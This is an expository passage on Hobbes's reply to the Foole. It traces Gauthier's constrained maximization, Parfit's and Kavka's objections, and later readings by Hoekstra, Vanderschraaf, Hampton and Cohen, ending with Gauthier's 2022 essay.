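Gauthier answered that this objection treats actions too much like beliefs. A belief can be judged true or false however someone arrived at it, but he saw no similar standard for single actions. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, and its benefits include the opportunities it opens up, such as the neighbour's help. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. The farmer therefore has sufficient reason to return the help, and his belief is true.

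Gauthier originally argued that the ordinary self-interest theory tells people to adopt his theory instead. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection to this argument. The two theories conflict, so Gauthier's is false if the self-interest theory is true, and if the self-interest theory is false, its advice gives no reason to adopt Gauthier's. Gauthier later argued for his theory directly, but Parfit thinks he still confuses a belief that benefits people with one they have evidence for. Gauthier conceded that his opponent's view was consistent, and claimed only that a theory is better if rational people do not have to outwit their own rationality. Even if he is right, the Foole can hold the opposing view without contradicting himself.

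### When a commitment turns out badly

Another of Parfit's examples led Gauthier to change the theory. Two people are alone on a desert island, and the first tries to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which is a sensible choice. But then the first, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that one had good reason to acquire, the second should refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

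In 1994 Gauthier rejected it and held that honouring an assurance is rational only if one expects to end up better off than if one had given none. Suppose someone rashly promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He may break the promise, because keeping it would leave him worse off than never having made it. But a man who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 must pay if it is worth $100 to him, because he still gains from the deal. Keeping a covenant normally passes this test even though A could get 1 by breaking it, since A gets 2/3 by keeping it and would have had 1/3 without it.

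Gauthier applied the same test to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A donor will pay you a million dollars tonight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that would make you ill for a day. Once he has paid, you keep the money whether or not you drink. Gauthier says that you should drink, because you are still better off than if you had never formed the intention. He points out that you would pay to be tied down and have the toxin poured into your mouth if nothing else would convince the donor, and that making up your mind to drink is cheaper. But this shows only that you have reason to bind yourself. Kavka could agree and still deny that someone who isn't tied down has any reason to drink.

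Threats usually fail the test. In another example, two farmers maintain a lane together, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane and is worse off than if he had made no threat and maintained the lane alone. Gauthier now withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence as rational.

The test also rules out some useful assurances. In a riskier version of the harvest, the first farmer scores 5 if neither helps the other. If his neighbour helps and he returns the help, he scores 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 with a probability of 0.2. An unconditional assurance would therefore give him an expected score of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But his neighbour knows that under the test he need not return the help in the unlucky case. She refuses to help because she can expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping him and 9 from refusing.

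To allow such assurances, Gauthier let people judge a whole policy rather than each commitment separately. The farmer can accept a loss this time if his policy of keeping assurances leaves him better off overall than having no policy. This change also brings back some threats. A firm may have reason to carry out a costly threat against a competitor who cuts prices if its policy of retaliation leaves it better off overall. Gauthier still excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, because the disaster of carrying one out would outweigh all the policy's gains.

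Parfit's 2001 reply targets the idea that past gains can justify a present loss. Suppose that the islander's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life, and that a rescue party has just landed. He is better off for having had the disposition, so on Gauthier's revised view he should refuse to hand over the coconut and be blown up just before his rescue. Parfit suggests that a disposition should have to benefit a person at the time he acts on it. This would allow the islander to give in to the threat, but it would also allow the farmer to leave for Florida, because by then he has received all the help his trustworthiness will bring him. Gauthier could instead go back to judging each commitment separately, but then he could no longer justify the risky assurances that he introduced policies to protect.

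### What the theory keeps from Hobbes

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier decided in the 1990s that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong starting point, and that a theory of cooperation should explain how people can give one another assurance. In the harvest example, the farmer still gains by not returning his neighbour's help, so he faces the Foole's temptation. But the neighbour acts first and has to decide whether to trust him. This sequence is closer to Hobbes's case, in which one party has already performed, than the simultaneous choice Gauthier analysed in 1986.

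Both versions of the theory keep Hobbes's assumption that reasons for keeping a covenant must start from each person's own aims, his condition that nobody has to restrain himself unless others do, and his idea that untrustworthy people lose the help of others. Gauthier gives up the view that the rationality of each act depends on its benefit to the agent, and with it the claim that breaking a covenant is always a bad bet. The constrained maximizer is much like Hobbes's just man, but Gauthier, unlike Hobbes, answers the Foole by arguing that being such a person is advantageous.

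Gauthier also does without an absolute sovereign, but this works only where people can judge one another well enough. Where cheats are hard to recognize or honest people are too few, straightforward maximization is rational by his own formula. Gauthier would then have to agree with the Foole, while Hobbes could still rely on the sovereign's punishments to make the Foole keep his covenant.

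## Rival readings and Gauthier's last answer

Gauthier thought Hobbes had missed the best answer to the Foole. Other scholars disagree about what Hobbes's answer was. They dispute whether he judges single acts or a general policy, whether his Foole cheats openly or in secret, why people would need a sovereign if the answer works, and whether a covenant gives people any reason to keep it besides their own advantage.

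### Single acts or a general rule

On Gauthier's 1969 reading, Hobbes considers covenants one at a time, and each breach is a bad bet given what the breaker can know. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), thought that Hobbes was recommending a rule. As Darwall explains this view, someone who faces very high stakes with poor evidence may do better to follow a rule than to trust his own judgement each time. The rule is to keep his covenants except when doing so threatens his life.

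Darwall compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a many-chambered gun. If the gun has 1,000 chambers and one bullet, a single shot may look like a fair risk for a large prize. But someone who plays 1,000 times, spinning the cylinder before each shot, has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

In a state of war, a man also has no good way of knowing his chance of getting caught in a breach. In the earlier example, where losing his confederates leaves him 10 worse off, a breach looks worthwhile if he puts that chance at one in a hundred, but it is worth 0 if the real chance is one in ten.

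In *The Rationality of Rule-Following* (1995), Kavka considered a rule that allows cheating in "platinum opportunities", where the gain is vast and the cheat will almost certainly get away with it. He granted that such a rule might offer more than strict honesty. But these opportunities are rare, and optimistic people deceive themselves into seeing them where they don't exist, so he thought trying to follow the rule would probably not be worth it. The Foole's examples are of this kind, since he imagines winning a crown that puts him beyond everyone's power.

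The text gives some support to both readings. Hobbes asks whether it is against the benefit of "the other to performe", which sounds like a question about one person and one covenant. But in chapter 14 he defines a law of nature as a general rule, and the confederates object to the breaker's opinion that he "may with reason do so", which is an opinion about covenants in general. The reply itself therefore fits Kavka's reading slightly better.

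Kavka's rule still differs from Gauthier's disposition. The rule protects people from their own bad judgement, so a man certain he would never get caught would have less use for it. A constrained maximizer keeps her covenant even if she knows that a breach would benefit her more. The two views are most similar where other people can judge character. Darwall points out that the only reliable way to get a reputation for keeping covenants may be to become someone who really accepts the third law of nature as a norm.

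Kavka himself had stated the main difficulty in 1983, that breaking a covenant accords with right reason if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain large enough. Robson (2015) quotes his sentence in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* as the most compelling objection to Hobbes. Joseph Carlsmith, in an essay for *Prometheus Journal*, thinks that both the case-by-case reading and the rule reading fail to answer the Foole, for empirical reasons. Kavka's rule is good advice for most people most of the time, but it gives a careful cheat little reason to comply when he has good evidence that he won't be caught.

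### Open and secret Fooles

As Robson reports, Hoekstra (1997) argued in *Hobbes and the Foole* that Hobbes was mainly answering an "explicit" Foole, who declares that injustice is reasonable, rather than the careful cheat. The explicit Foole is plainly unwise, because he warns the people whose help he needs. Robson adds that, on Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes would have a person follow his interest where a covenant really does conflict with it.

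Hobbes's reply supports Hoekstra, since it concerns a man who "declares" that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his helpers. But the Foole's challenge supports Hoekstra's critics, because the Foole speaks in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue", so he usually keeps his opinion to himself. Peter Hayes, answering Hoekstra in 1999, wrote that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one". Robson agrees, because any argument that works against a secret cheat also works against an open one, who is easier to catch.

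Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, thinks Hobbes was mistaken to treat breaking the rules as a public announcement. On Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes does not make that mistake, but he also does not answer the silent Foole.

If Hoekstra is right, Gauthier repaired Hobbes's answer to serve a purpose Hobbes had not intended. Gauthier needs an answer to the silent cheat because he claims people have reason to keep covenants even when nobody would learn of a breach. His answer is translucency, which makes every Foole partly explicit.

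Robson offers the silent Foole a different reason to keep his covenants. He argues that a person's first breaches bring heavy guilt, but that once he gets used to it he will break many more covenants and run a much higher risk of discovery. If each breach carries a risk of one in a hundred, a man who commits a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of getting caught at least once. Robson also suggests that a habitual cheat may come to see everyone else as untrustworthy and find that view hard to live with. These are good reasons for most people, but they don't apply to a man without guilt who cheats only once or twice. Robson grants that someone with three months to live may reasonably cheat if he can hide it for that long.

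In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) examined Hobbes's answer with a model in which members of a community meet repeatedly in pairs, often with new partners, and each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone follows what Vanderschraaf calls the Humean strategy, after David Hume. They perform for innocent partners and refuse to perform for guilty ones. People are guilty if they have ever broken a covenant with someone who was ready to keep it.

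In the payoffs used earlier, someone who expects to make *m* covenants gets 2*m*/3 by keeping them all. If he breaks the first, he gets 1 from it and then 1/3 from each of the others, because nobody will cooperate with him again. Keeping them is better when

2*m*/3 > 1 + (*m* − 1)/3,

which is true whenever *m* is greater than 2. A Foole with three covenants ahead of him gets 2 by keeping them and only 5/3 by breaking the first.

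Vanderschraaf shows that Hobbes's reply to the Foole works only if the community is stable enough for people to expect further dealings, and if its members reward performance and punish breaches. If they perform for everyone regardless of past conduct, the Foole does best by cheating all of them. If nobody ever performs, he does best by not performing either. Hobbes gives no argument that people will reward and punish in this way, so the model shows only that keeping covenants can be rational, when he wanted to show that it must be.

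The result also depends on common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and can work out what follows. Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined a community in which it is common knowledge that everyone is rational and that nobody will live to make more than, say, a million covenants. Nobody would have reason to perform the last covenant, because there would be no later ones to lose. Nobody would then risk anything by breaking the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier covenant. People who lack common knowledge of a limit cannot start this argument, so knowing less may allow them to cooperate.

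People can also know too little about who is guilty to punish them. In one computer model, agents swapped lists of known cheats when they met, and those who followed the Humean strategy did better than the cheats. But nobody in that model lied. When Vanderschraaf let cheats add their innocent victims to their lists, the cheats came out ahead, because honest agents began punishing innocent ones. He thinks communities need institutions, such as credit bureaus, to keep reliable records, and he judges Hobbes's answer inconclusive.

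Vanderschraaf then gives the Foole the Lydian shepherd's ring of invisibility, with the added power to pass as somebody else. Masked robbers and thieves who use stolen credit card numbers come close to having such a ring. Even this Invisible Foole may have reason to keep his covenants. The ring could fail, and the community might never forgive someone it caught using it. Or his victims might lose patience and stop keeping covenants with anyone, and this could spread until he had nobody left to exploit. But both arguments depend on other people reacting this harshly, and the Invisible Foole has no general reason to expect that.

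The ring is a greater problem for Gauthier's 1986 theory. Suppose it lets a straightforward maximizer seem honest and exploit every constrained maximizer he meets, so that *q* is 1. By Gauthier's formula, constraint has the higher expected utility only if *p* is greater than (*r* + 1)/*r*, which is at least 2, but *p* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Constraint therefore has the lower expected utility however many honest people there are, unless Gauthier adopts Vanderschraaf's argument that cheating would eventually destroy the cooperation the cheat depends on.

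### Why people would still need a sovereign

Hobbes's answer to the Foole also creates a problem for him if it succeeds. Jean Hampton set out the problem in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), in a passage that the class handout *Hobbes’s Laws of Nature* (2010) reproduces. Alice agrees to trade her horse for Bill's cow, and she has to hand over the horse first. If Hobbes has refuted the Foole, it is rational for Bill to give her the cow once he has the horse. Alice can work this out, so it is rational for her to go first. People in the state of nature would then regularly make and keep agreements, and they would seem not to need a sovereign.

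Hobbes did not accept this conclusion. In chapter 14 he warns against performing first, and in chapter 17 he writes that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". These passages are easiest to reconcile with his answer to the Foole if Alice must consider what Bill will do, and Bill may reason badly. Hampton's own explanation was that many people are too short-sighted to see what they would gain by cooperating. Gauthier's 1969 distinction between motivation and security serves the same purpose.

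This reply works much better for some covenants than for others. With the usual payoffs, Alice should go first if she thinks Bill is more likely than not to perform. But if the agreement is to lay down their weapons, and betrayal would leave her with −10 instead of 0, she needs to be about 97 per cent sure that he will perform. So a few bad reasoners are enough to prevent peace, even if they would not prevent trade in horses and cows.

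Green (2012), in *Hobbes on the laws of nature*, thinks it important for Hobbes that his answer to the Foole is incomplete, because a complete one would show that people could live in peace without a state. Green also notices that Hobbes needs some trust to exist already, since the Foole can lose his place in a confederacy only if confederacies exist. Their members promise to risk their lives for one another, and Green argues that Hobbes's theory makes such promises invalid. Hobbes says in chapter 17 that small groups do form but are too small to give lasting security. He therefore allows for limited trust before there is a sovereign, though he does not explain very well how it arises.

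Kavka drew a similar lesson from the wording of the reply. Hobbes threatens the covenant-breaker with exclusion from a whole society united for defence, and Kavka took this as a sign that Hobbes did not think individuals could keep one another honest merely by each refusing to deal with cheats. Johan Olsthoorn, in *Hobbes on Justice* (2024), emphasizes Hobbes's claim that norms of justice have no place outside the commonwealth. This reading fits the remark in chapter 15 that covenants become valid only with civil power, but it is harder to reconcile with the case of the ransomed prisoner, who must pay his captor although they have no common sovereign.

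Setting up a sovereign may require the cooperation that people in the state of nature cannot achieve. A ruler has no power until enough people obey and help him, and each person may prefer to leave that to the others. Haji (1989) argues in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma* that Hobbes's people could not overcome this problem. Hampton denied that setting up a sovereign is a prisoner's dilemma. She thought it rational for them to submit, but doubted that their psychology would let them. Haji adds that even a successful sovereign would not reconcile duty with self-interest where the two conflict, but would only remove the conflict by making breaches unprofitable.

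Gauthier could accept the consequence that troubled Hampton because he wanted rational people to cooperate without a sovereign, but Hobbes could not accept it. Constrained maximization is therefore an unlikely theory to find in *Leviathan*, since it weakens Hobbes's main argument to the extent that it works.

### Reasons that are not reasons of advantage

In chapter 14 Hobbes writes that a man who has given up a right has a duty "not to make voyd that voluntary act of his own". He compares injustice to contradicting oneself in an argument. These remarks suggest that a covenant binds simply because the person made it. But in his reply to the Foole, Hobbes equates what is against reason with what is against a person's benefit.

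Darwall finds the same two lines of thought in *Leviathan*. In one, the obligation to keep a covenant follows from the definitions of covenant, right and obligation. In the other, people ought to keep covenants because doing so preserves their lives. If the right of nature rests on the importance of a man's survival, it is hard to see how he could lay it down just by making a promise. Darwall thinks Kavka's reading offers a solution. Someone who adopts the rule of keeping covenants no longer decides each case by his own judgement of what is in his interest, and in that sense he has laid down his right.

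Scholars have tried several other ways of reconciling the two. Peacock, in *Obligation and Advantage in Hobbes' Leviathan* (2010), argues that obligation and advantage are different ideas for Hobbes but always coincide in fact. Abizadeh, in *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*, separates prudential reasons, which concern a person's own good, from reasons of right, which include contractual obligations owed to others. *Reason and Justice* (2024) traces both the vagueness of Hobbes's reply and the contradictions among his interpreters to a tension he never resolved between what John Rawls called the rational and the reasonable. Roughly, the rational is the pursuit of one's own ends, and the reasonable is the willingness to live by fair terms.

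Kiesselbach, in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, argues that Hobbes was never satisfied with his attempts to prove that people should always keep contracts. Hobbes gave up an early idea that contractual obligation was a matter of physical laws, and then came to doubt that prudence could explain it either.

Gauthier was less certain after 1986 about what Hobbes had believed. In "Hobbes's Social Contract" (1988) he admitted that the text does not settle whether Hobbes thought people could commit themselves to act against their later interest. Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, suggests that Hobbes was moving towards the view that they could. He reads the reply as an unfinished argument that it is sometimes prudent to stop oneself from being fully prudent later. If Lovett is right, Hobbes had part of the idea that Gauthier said Hobbes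 never stated. But the argument still had to be finished, and Gauthier's whole difficulty with Parfit lay in finishing it.

Gauthier gave his last answer in "The True and Only Moral Philosophy", which first appeared in 2022 in a collection of his essays. Cohen, in *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, a review of that collection, explains that the argument depends on what Gauthier called normative primitives, considerations that justify other things without needing justification themselves. In earlier essays Gauthier had thought the right of nature was Hobbes's only primitive. He now treated the laws of nature as primitives too, so that they give people reasons in their own right.

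Gauthier begins by answering the Foole in terms of self-interest, saying that "individual benefit is greater among covenant keepers than breakers". People do benefit more in a group of keepers than in a group of breakers, but the Foole wants to be a breaker among keepers. Cohen makes the same objection, saying that the Foole sees perfectly well the benefits of deception and of living off others.

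Gauthier also replies that the Foole "has no conception of cooperation". The Foole thinks of a covenant as a way to change what other people will do for him, and misses that it also changes what he has reason to do. According to Gauthier, people who covenant create reasons that "cannot be identified with or reduced to reasons of advantage", and these reasons should override self-interest.

This theory differs from constrained maximization. In 1986 Gauthier derived the reason to keep a covenant from the benefits of being disposed to keep covenants, and Parfit could ask why those benefits should make it rational to do something that leaves the agent worse off. In 2022 the reason comes from the covenant itself, so Parfit's question no longer arises. Gauthier had asked for an independent reason of this kind in 1963. But he had also wanted to show self-interested people why they should accept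 such reasons, and the new theory does much less to show that.

Cohen objects that a Foole who sees only reasons of benefit lacks a capacity, as a colour-blind person does, but has made no error of reasoning. Talk of other reasons will sound mysterious to him. Cohen borrows the comparison from the philosopher W. K. Frankena, who used it in 1939 about people who could not see the moral properties that G. E. Moore described. Frankena added that Moore's followers might instead be hallucinating, and the Foole could say the same about Gauthier. Cohen also finds it unclear whether Gauthier's new "mode of deliberation" gives people new reasons to weigh or a new way of weighing them.

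Cohen thinks the Foole might still have reason to become someone who recognizes reasons other than his own benefit. People who marry or have children know that they may come to care about things for which they would give up their own benefit, and they may still have good reason to go ahead. But Cohen doubts that appeals to benefit alone can settle whether one should want to be such a person. He also thinks society may be able to let the Foole win the argument, as long as its institutions make most people keep their word.

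Carlsmith's criticism concerns Gauthier's earlier reading from conventional reason, but it also applies here. He thinks Gauthier saw that Hobbes needed a rational justification for limiting the pursuit of self-interest, not a proof that honesty is always in one's interest. He argues that Gauthier could not supply this justification within Hobbes's framework, because moral limits on self-interest cannot give reasons to a person as Hobbes describes him. Gauthier's last essay meets this criticism only by adding a second basic source of reasons to the framework. Cohen sees hints of such a source in *Leviathan* but says Hobbes did not explore it. Abizadeh also thinks covenants create reasons of a separate kind, but he disagrees with Gauthier about where they come from. In a reply to critics, he maintains that the laws of nature themselves are purely prudential.
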